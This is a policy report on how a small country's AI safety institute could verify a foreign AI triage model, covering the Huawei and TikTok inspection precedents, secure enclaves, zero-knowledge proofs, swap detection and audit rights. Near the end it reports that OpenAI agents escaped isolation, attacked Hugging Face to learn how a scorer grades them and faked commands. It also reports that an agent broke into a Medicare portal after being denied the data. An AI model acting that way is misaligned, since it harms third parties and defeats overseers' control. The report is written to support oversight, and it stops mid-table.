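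An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, published a report on the centre each year. The accountants Ernst & Young also checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. They concluded that it could, but two problems in 2020 show how an inspected company can slow its inspectors down even without meaning to. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests, and the letter from Huawei that authorised the centre's director to spend money and hire staff lapsed in December. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that neither problem harmed the centre's work.

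In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) mentions 70 full copies of OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw. Engineers who fix a flaw in one copy can easily miss it in the others.

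In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused any of them.

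For most of its history, though, the centre could not show that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. It first tried in 2011 by building programs from Huawei's source code and comparing them with the installed ones. This failed because Huawei's staff had been sending only the parts of the code for features British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code, and apparently did so from 2017.

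Even with the full code, the comparison was difficult because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same code. The centre eventually matched one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because their networks lacked other things it depended on. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a match proves nothing about the quality of the code.

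This history makes the board's early conclusions look too generous. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) assured the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", five years after the first failed attempt to match the code. By its report on 2018, the board was offering only "limited assurance". Arvenia's institute should ask to do its own build of Sorrel on the first day of an inspection, before anyone spends months reading code that may be incomplete.

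Inspectors also had to spend time on different versions of the same product. In 2019 Britain's four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. It couldn't rely on inspections in other countries either, because Huawei provided no evidence that it sold the same versions there. Small countries that hope to share an inspection would therefore have to make the provider sell them all the same version.

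### Oracle and TikTok

The United States tried to negotiate an arrangement that would use a trusted intermediary to oversee TikTok, the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance then controlled. Officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users or influence which videos they saw. In August 2022 TikTok proposed that Oracle, an American software company, store the data and inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine. The government rejected the plan, and the appeals court that later heard the case described the proposal and the government's reasons (D.C. Circuit, 2024).

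One problem was the amount of code. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes a Justice Department official's statement that TikTok had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows, and that Oracle expected a review to take three years even if the code didn't change. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have had to do most of the reading.

TikTok's witnesses replied that the government was demanding a perfect review, which no company's software could pass. William Farrell, a TikTok security officer, said Oracle could start with the riskiest code, such as the phone app, and scan the rest automatically. Steven Weber, an expert witness for TikTok, argued that reviewing each change would be much less work than reviewing all the existing code. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about size, since software companies routinely review changes this way.

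It doesn't answer the government's other objection, which was that permitted and forbidden behaviour would look the same from outside. If the app shows fewer videos about a protest, users may have lost interest or someone may have adjusted the algorithm. The U.S. government (2024) also objected to the limits on its power to stop the app. Officials could stop it if TikTok blocked Oracle's inspection, failed to pay Oracle or released code Oracle had not reviewed, but not because they were worried about the algorithm itself.

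Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law that December, and the Supreme Court upheld it a month later. TikTok had meanwhile put parts of its plan into practice, given Oracle access to its source code and hired three outside security firms.

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is supposed to retrain it on American data and review the source code with Oracle's help. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that ByteDance keeps control of the source code and may still be able to manipulate what people see.

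Oracle's part in the review remains unclear. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the company in May to ask whether its employees would review any code themselves and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance licensed. He said Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He also doubted that reviewers would notice malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch. Oracle owns part of the venture and stores its data, so it isn't as independent as an auditor should be. A government that relies on an intermediary should choose one with no stake in the provider, and require it to report directly to the government and publish at least a summary, as the Huawei board did.

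### Diebold and other people's code

The dispute between North Carolina and Diebold, an American maker of voting machines, is relevant to any product with parts from several firms, although it was domestic. In 2005 the state began requiring voting-machine suppliers to name their programmers and to place in escrow all source code relevant to how their systems worked. Election officials and the chairs of the state's political parties could review the code. DWW's *US states pulling out all stops to test voting machines* reports that a violation was a felony and could also bring a civil fine of up to $100,000.

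Diebold told a court that it couldn't comply because its machines used other companies' software, including Microsoft Windows, whose source code it did not have. The judge refused to exempt it. According to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*, the state offered a partial solution, requiring suppliers only to say where other companies had placed their code in escrow, not to hand it over. Diebold withdrew anyway in December 2005, saying that it could not account for all its software by the deadline. Robertson (2005), in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, reported that some counties might struggle to buy machines in time.

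Diebold's objection was partly fair, because a company shouldn't face a felony charge for failing to deliver code it has never had. But a competitor said it regularly complied with escrow rules in other states, so such rules were not impossible for the industry. Arvenia could easily repeat North Carolina's mistake by requiring Tessel to deposit "all software" in Sorrel, since Tessel has no copy of Orrin's model. Arvenia would do better to ask each firm to deposit its own part, and to check before the law takes effect that at least two suppliers can comply.

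### Whether secrets leaked

No leak of source code from the Banbury centre has become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained the code would be unlikely to announce it. The precautions were strict. British security teams and Huawei's headquarters both approved the building, and new recruits worked under escort until they received their clearance, which typically took six months. One recruit failed the checks and had to leave.

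Inspectors also learn about flaws that attackers could use, and this knowledge may be more sensitive than the code. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on a personal blog, asked whether the centre's real purpose was to find weaknesses that GCHQ could use for spying, but offered no proof. The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about each flaw at the same time. In rare cases, it could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protected its own networks. It did so in 2019, so for a while British officials knew more than Huawei about a serious flaw in Huawei's equipment. Tessel would be right to ask for a deadline by which Arvenia must report every flaw.

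American officials described a leak of user data at TikTok. People familiar with the company told investigators that employees had sent restricted information about American users through an internal chat system with servers in China. A code review would not have caught this, because employees, not the app, were sending the data.

### Whether inspection settled political distrust

The distrusted companies all faced restrictions despite inspection. In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The United States barred Kaspersky from selling its software to American customers in 2024, nearly seven years after the company offered its code for review. Kaspersky listed its centre in Woburn, Massachusetts, in February 2023 but no longer does. ByteDance had to give up control of TikTok's American business.

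Inspection seems to have been more than a formality in Huawei's case, since British operators used its equipment for a decade with a fairly good knowledge of its defects. The NCSC still considered inspection the best way to manage the risk, even while severely criticising the company. Britain's decision in 2020 followed new American sanctions, not the discovery of a hidden backdoor. Because of the sanctions, Huawei had to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about some of the new products.

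The US sanctions also covered the inspection centre because it belonged to Huawei's British company, and this delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment. Huawei and the NCSC eventually moved it into a separate company. An importing country that lets a provider own the inspection centre should plan from the start for the possibility that sanctions on the provider will also apply to the centre.

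Inspectors can establish what a program does today, but politicians often worry about what a foreign government might make the company do later. The D.C. Circuit noted that American officials did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and thought they lacked the visibility and resources to check. Weber replied that governments use outside monitors precisely when they don't trust a company. He is right about promises that a monitor can verify, such as where a company stores its data. Inspection is much less useful against a future order from a hostile government, particularly if the company can update the software overnight.

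### What carries over to AI

Much of this experience applies to Tessel's code, which is ordinary software and far smaller than TikTok's. A few vetted inspectors could read the important parts in a secure room. Orrin's model is harder to inspect this way because its weights are easy to copy, it may change every few months, and the inspectors need expensive computers to run it.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Whoever takes the file has the whole model, while someone who steals part of Huawei's code still has to work out how to use it. But an inspector can memorise a scoring rule and not 70 billion numbers, so a room that strictly limits outgoing data can protect weights quite well. If inspectors may take out 10 megabytes of notes and results a day, smuggling out the whole file would take about 38 years. The limit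 would not protect a short secret, such as an unusual training method.

Frequent changes are a bigger problem. The Huawei centre had about 39 staff and aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. Orrin might replace its model several times in that period. Weber's proposal to review only the changes doesn't work for weights either, because retraining may slightly alter billions of numbers, which nobody can read like lines of code. The institute would have to repeat its tests on each new version, but it can automate most of them, so this should cost much less than a new inspection.

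Escrow could help with old versions. If Orrin deposited a frozen copy of each model it supplied for Sorrel, investigators could run the right one after a patient's death, even if Orrin had since withdrawn it. Because many thieves would want these files, the escrow agent would need much better security than a firm that stores payroll software code.

Reading code takes little more than an office computer, but running a large model takes specialised processors, and examining its internal workings as it runs takes even more computing power. Huawei could justify paying for its centre because Britain was an important market, but Orrin has no such reason to build one for Arvenia. Several small countries could share the cost, or their inspectors could work on Orrin's own machines.

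Using Orrin's machines would be cheaper and would keep the weights in Corland. The inspectors should make sure the agreement lets them run the model, since the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices could not query the main model they were investigating. Orrin might also be able to watch their tests or give them a different model from the one that answers Arvenia's nurses, since a locked room and a confidentiality agreement protect only Orrin.

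## Enclaves and proofs: testing a model without receiving it

Arvenia's institute wants to test Orrin's model even though Orrin won't hand over the weights, and to confirm months later that the nurses are still using the model it tested. Engineers use some of the same tools for both jobs, so people often confuse the two jobs. But the institute can't tell from a secret test in March which model is running in June, and it can't judge a model's quality from proof that the model hasn't changed since March.

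### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it creates each time it starts, so a cloud company that examined that memory on its own machine would find only scrambled data.

The operator could still lie about which program is running, so the chip issues an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program. The maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The statement identifies the program by its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

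Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for using an enclave when two organisations each have something to hide. For Orrin and the institute, it would go roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and pays for it. It can switch the machine off but cannot look inside.
2. Each side asks the chip for an attestation and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The request includes a new random number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a current one.
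3. Orrin supplies a dummy model and the institute supplies invented patients, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. Orrin sends its weights and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The institute sends its patient notes and the program that scores the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out the secret parts, provided the software in the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
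6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Orrin never sees the notes, just as the institute never receives the weights. Hiding the notes protects the patients. It also protects the test, because a developer that has seen the questions may train its next model on them, even by accident.

### What the trials have achieved

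OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of test, ran a very small trial of the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the steps, but neither had put anything valuable in the enclave.

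In 2026, Google allowed its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to be tested against confidential questions, as announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The research institute AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute, which was in much the same position as Arvenia's, used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

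The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of the model's code, because some of it was proprietary and too hard to rewrite for the pilot. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The pilot therefore protected well against questions leaking into training data by accident, which is probably the more common problem, but less well against a company determined to cheat. It doesn't change the judgment Brundage and colleagues had made in January 2026, that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company were not yet feasible.

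Model size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes. Testing the largest models would take many linked enclaves, which Trask and colleagues leave for later work.

Enclaves also used to be expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave, and was about a hundred times slower. Most of the difference came from the ordinary processors. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that switching on the enclave of an H100 graphics processor reduced its speed by 15% with one user and by under 3%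 with 64 simultaneous requests. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which might shorten negotiations over those agreements.

### Proof without a special chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "this hidden model produced these answers". *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) builds an audit on this idea. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which keeps them hidden from others and prevents the provider from swapping them later. The auditor then sends a test. The provider runs it on its own machines and returns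 the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

To make the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The proof shows that they hold without revealing the numbers in them. In the experiments, checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second or less, while making one could take minutes.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could also prove that a provider had trained the committed weights on a committed dataset. Their models were small, an image classifier and a film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Comparing a set of flower photographs with a copyright holder's pictures cost $108. An audit that required retraining the recommender with altered inputs cost $8,456. The method hides the weights but reveals the model's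 architecture.

Proofs for language models have become much cheaper since then:

- *ZKTorch* (2025) needed 599 seconds for GPT-2, where an earlier system took 3,601 on the same hardware.
- *Sable* (2026) gives figures that work out at about 0.4 seconds per token for an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 13 billion weights, and about 0.02 seconds for Sable on one with 32 billion. Sable used a faster processor, however, and does not yet hide the weights. A rival called FlashProve does hide them, at a similar cost for each weight in use.
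- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the model's layers, in a single run.

Some methods are still far slower. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one that takes 150 seconds per token on a model with 8 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for the systems it compares. Where the developers also timed the model without a proof, adding the proof made it ten to a thousand times slower.

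At those rates, a proof would be practical for Arvenia. If each of the institute's 2,200 test cases uses 300 tokens, the test has 660,000 tokens, and proving them all would take between about four hours and a week. The proof would take longer if Orrin's model is larger than the ones in the comparison, which it may well be.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware, and enclaves where the parties trust the hardware. For Sorrel, it also matters who sees the patients' notes. In a zero-knowledge audit of this kind, Orrin sees them because it runs the test. It can't adjust the committed model to suit the notes, but it could train its next model on them, so the institute would need new cases each time. An enclave hides the notes as well as the weights, so it suits the institute better if the institute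 trusts the chip.

### Matching the audited model to the one in use

Neither kind of test shows what the hospitals are running. For Tessel's installed program, the institute can calculate the hash on the hospital's own machine and compare it with the hash of the version it audited. This works only if the institute can connect the installed program to the source code it read, which requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who builds the program from the same code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Without one, matching hashes show that two hospitals have the same program but not what the program does. Huawei's products lacked reproducible builds for years, so British inspectors struggled to match them to the source code.

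Orrin's weights need no build step, because the file that training produces is the file that runs. But that file is in Corland. Orrin could send the hash of the audited model every morning while using a cheaper model to answer the nurses, so the hash has to come from the machine that answers them.

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to do this. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. Another enclave, which serves the users, checks its model's hash against the public record and stops if the two differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that connects it to the question, the model and the audit result. Tessel's software could store that statement with the patient's record, and an investigator could check it years later. The hash should also cover the system prompt and the filters.

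Proofs could do the same job without an enclave. At the rates above, a proof for a single patient would take between 6 seconds and 4.5 minutes, and it could arrive after the nurse had her answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs for commercial services, in which a published commitment fixes the weights before any proof begins. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that gives up the usual cryptographic assumptions to run in milliseconds.

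All of this requires Orrin's cooperation, and Orrin may see no reason to rebuild its service for one country's hospitals.

### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

An auditor can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the commercial service. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two honest replies will usually differ. The test therefore counts how many positions in a pair of replies contain the same token, and calculates

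distance = (average matches within the trusted replies) + (average within the service's replies) − 2 × (average between the two sets)

If one model produced all the replies, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If trusted replies share 12 tokens on average, the service's replies also share 12, and pairs with one reply from each set share only 9, the distance is 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

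With about 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real alteration about three times in four. The alterations were watermarks, which mark text as machine-made, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, one of them about as much as another company's model would.

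Cai and colleagues tried to defeat such tests and mostly succeeded. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized version. Asking the model its name is useless because the provider can instruct it to give any name. The test from Gao and colleagues lost nearly all its power when only 20% of the replies came from a quantized model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and that enclaves are the most robust solution.

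Newer tests are better at detecting services that send only some requests to a substitute model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher statistical power in such cases, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the substitute's share of the traffic. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify an honest service.

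Orrin's weights are secret, so the institute has no trusted copy to compare with the live service. If Orrin agrees to an enclave test, the institute can run its comparison prompts on the audited weights there, keep the replies as a reference, and later send the same prompts to the live service with the same settings. It should send them through an ordinary hospital account, mixed in with real traffic, so that Orrin can't easily treat them differently.

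Much cheaper methods can monitor a model for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens of its reply. In tests on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at one OpenAI model's prices. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found that one hosting firm's services each changed at a rate of about 2.2 times a year.

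Many services don't reveal token probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change in the model is enough to change which token appears. The paper also describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Because such faults can occur without any intent to deceive, an importing country needs these checks even for providers it trusts.

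### A silent update to Sorrel

Orrin replaces its model at 2 a.m. without telling anyone. A check of the hospital's machines finds nothing, because the hash of Tessel's program hasn't changed. If Orrin runs the model in an enclave, the next attestation carries a new hash, and Tessel's software can warn the hospital before a nurse relies on the new model's answers. Without an enclave, a test run every hour would probably reveal the change within a few hours.

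Neither alarm shows whether patients are worse off. To find out, the institute has to run its 2,200 cases again and compare the old and new results for each patient. Suppose the old model got 495 cases wrong and the new one gets 525 wrong. The error rate has risen from 22.5% to 23.9%, but two separate samples of this size could easily differ that much by chance.

Both tests used the same patients, though, so the institute has better evidence. It finds that 45 cases went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the update had made Sorrel neither better nor worse, about 30 of those 60 cases should have gone each way, with a standard deviation of √60 / 2, or about 3.9. Forty-five is nearly four standard deviations above 30, so the update almost certainly made Sorrel worse on cases like these. The institute should then check whether most of the 45 patients speak the minority language.

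The model's answers vary even without an update, so the institute should run the cases twice during the original audit to learn how many levels change between runs.

### Which changes should trigger a new audit

Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to lapse automatically when an important condition behind it fails. A finding about Sorrel depends on Orrin's model, the instructions and filters around it, Tessel's code, the patients, and how nurses use the answers.

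It would be simple to require a full audit whenever a hash changes, but this would be a bad rule. Correcting a spelling mistake changes a program's hash completely, while an outbreak of malaria changes no hash at all. Orrin would also have a reason to put off security repairs. A graded response makes more sense:

| Change | How the institute could notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin replaces or retrains its model | New hash in the attestation, or the hourly test | Rerun all cases at once; full audit if accuracy falls, overall or for any group |
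| Orrin quantizes the model or moves it to different processors | The same | Rerun all cases; stop there if the levels hardly change |
| Someone edits the system prompt or a filter | New hash, if it covers them; otherwise notice from the firm | Rerun all cases, and add new ones aimed at the edit |
| Tessel changes how it scores symptoms | New hash of the installed program | Read the changed code and rerun all cases |
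| Tessel corrects wording on the screen | The same | Read the change; no new audit unless it could alter what nurses do |
| Sorrel reaches a new region, language or kind of patient | Hospital records | New audit on those patients |
| A serious incident, or nurses overruling Sorrel much more often | Hospital reports and logs | Investigate; new audit if the cause could affect other patients |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in the enclave's chip | Warning from the chip maker or researchers | Stop relying on its attestations until a repair; repeat any test the flaw could have affected |

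The institute should decide before an update how large a fall in accuracy matters, because afterwards Tessel will argue that the fall is small and worried doctors will argue that it isn't. It also needs a plan for the days the rerun takes. Hospitals could stay on the old model if Orrin keeps it available, or go back to the paper chart.

### What the institute still has to trust

An enclave moves much of the trust from Orrin to the chip's maker. The usual makers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, so a country that imports American AI may also depend on the exporting country for the equipment to check it. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. A government with power over both might be able to make them do so. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so outsiders can't rebuild and compare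 them.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves, including ways to extract data or interfere with a program. Makers issue fixes, and a user can reject a chip whose attestation shows outdated software, but nobody can rule out a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different makers' enclaves. This makes a false result harder to produce but puts the secrets at more risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A country that distrusts the chip makers could insist on zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematical assumptions instead. Some versions also need a one-off setup that is secure as long as at least one participant was honest.

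Enclaves and proofs cannot establish whether the institute chose the right test. Proving that the 98% in Tessel's file is accurate would not make it a better measure of safety. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their method doesn't protect against tampering with the training data, since a proof of training shows which data the provider used but not whether the data was sound. The institute has the same reason to doubt its own records. If hospitals recorded the wrong urgency level for some of the 2,200 patients, the error rate the institute receives will be wrong even though its signature is valid.

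## Audit rights for the importing country's AI safety institute

Arvenia's institute can run old cases through the hospitals' own copy of Sorrel, but for nearly everything else it needs Tessel or Orrin to cooperate. An audit right puts someone else under a legal duty to let the institute examine a system, so it doesn't have to ask for a favour each time.

The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished claims from liberties in 1913. If the institute has a claim to access against Orrin, Orrin has a duty to provide it. If the institute has only a liberty, for example to write to Orrin and ask for access, it does nothing wrong by acting, but nobody has to help. If Orrin can refuse access without breaching a duty, the institute doesn't have an audit right.

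Most institutes test models under voluntary agreements, which is why the British institute could not require Anthropic to provide Mythos 5.1. But a government can make such an agreement in weeks, and a developer may speak more freely to a body that can't fine it. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

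Some voluntary agreements create rights. If Orrin signs a binding contract promising the institute ten days of access, the institute can sue if Orrin doesn't provide it. But Orrin is free not to sign, and it can decline to renew the contract.

### Four sources of a right

| Source | Who has the duty | What happens on refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every firm the law covers | Fines, orders, sometimes prosecution | Hard to enforce against a firm with no staff or money in the country |
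| Condition of market entry | A firm that wants to sell | It cannot sell | Little use against a firm that is content to leave |
| Purchase contract | The seller that signed | Lost payment, damages, termination | Doesn't reach the seller's suppliers |
| Agreement between governments | The exporting country's government | Protest, or a formal dispute if the agreement provides for one | The provider has no duty unless its own country's law creates one |

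A condition of market entry normally rests on a statute too, but the penalty is a sales ban rather than a fine. A large developer might treat a $20,000 fine as a cost of doing business, but not a sales ban. If the condition covers source code, it is also the most likely of the four to conflict with a trade agreement.

Arvenia can get a contract fastest, because the ministry is about to buy something and Tessel wants the sale. The contract won't protect patients in a private clinic that buys Sorrel on Tessel's standard terms, so Arvenia eventually needs a statute as well. An agreement with Corland would help most with Orrin, which has no staff in Arvenia to receive an order. But a government that promises access can also interrupt it, as the US government did with the British institute's for 17 days.

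### What institutes can demand in 2026

Six of the best-known national institutes have no power of their own to compel a developer to do anything.

| Institute | Where it sits | What can happen if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Science and technology department | No legal consequence |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, the standards agency | No penalty from CAISI, which tests by agreement |
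| Japan's institute | A government agency for information technology | The government can investigate and give advice, without penalties |
| South Korea's institute | A state-funded research institute | The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore's institute | A university research centre | No legal consequence |
| India's institute | A network of universities and other partners | No penalty from the institute |
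| EU AI Office | European Commission | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

South Korea and Japan have both passed AI laws, but neither gave its AI safety institute inspection powers. Under the Korean Act, the science ministry can demand documents and send officials into a firm's premises if it suspects a breach. It can then order the firm to correct the breach and fine it up to 30 million won for ignoring the order. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, firms are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalty if they don't.

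The EU AI Office is the exception because it was set up as a regulator and also tests models. It could demand access to Orrin's model but would normally leave Sorrel to a national authority.

Australia plans to divide auditing and enforcement between its AI safety institute and a new regulator. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, it described a technical hub that would work alongside existing regulators, and it created no new binding duties, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. A year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, the government promised a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents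 rapidly. The institute would carry out the checks. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and strengthen security both during development and after release.

This division suits a small country fairly well. The institute keeps its technical staff and working relationships, while the regulator deals with developers that refuse access. Developers might become more guarded if the institute's findings can reach the regulator, but the British institute's experience suggests that friendly relations aren't always enough to get access. Australia still has to pass the law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

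### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation, and in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* they are unusually frank about what OpenAI let them examine. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI.

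The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. At its busiest, that agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the investigators would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

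The scope was narrower than a regulator would want. Six of the seven questions were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The period in scope ended on 13 July, although the agents continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure afterwards. OpenAI covered its response and plans in its own technical report, but checking it wasn't part of the investigators' job.

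The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed.

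OpenAI could also redact the agents' reasoning from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators also negotiated a first-page statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Arvenia should include a similar statement in its reports so that readers can judge how much the secrecy matters.

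Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But an investigator who depends on the next invitation has a reason to be tactful that an inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't have.

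OpenAI also deserves some credit. Its researchers answered questions during a crisis, and it gave the investigators more data when they asked. Platformer points out that the company did not have to publish so much detail. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. This attack began inside an evaluation, so OpenAI had no duty to report it under that law.

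### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

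| Period | Length | What caused the delay | Term that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | A duty to monitor agents and review their logs promptly |
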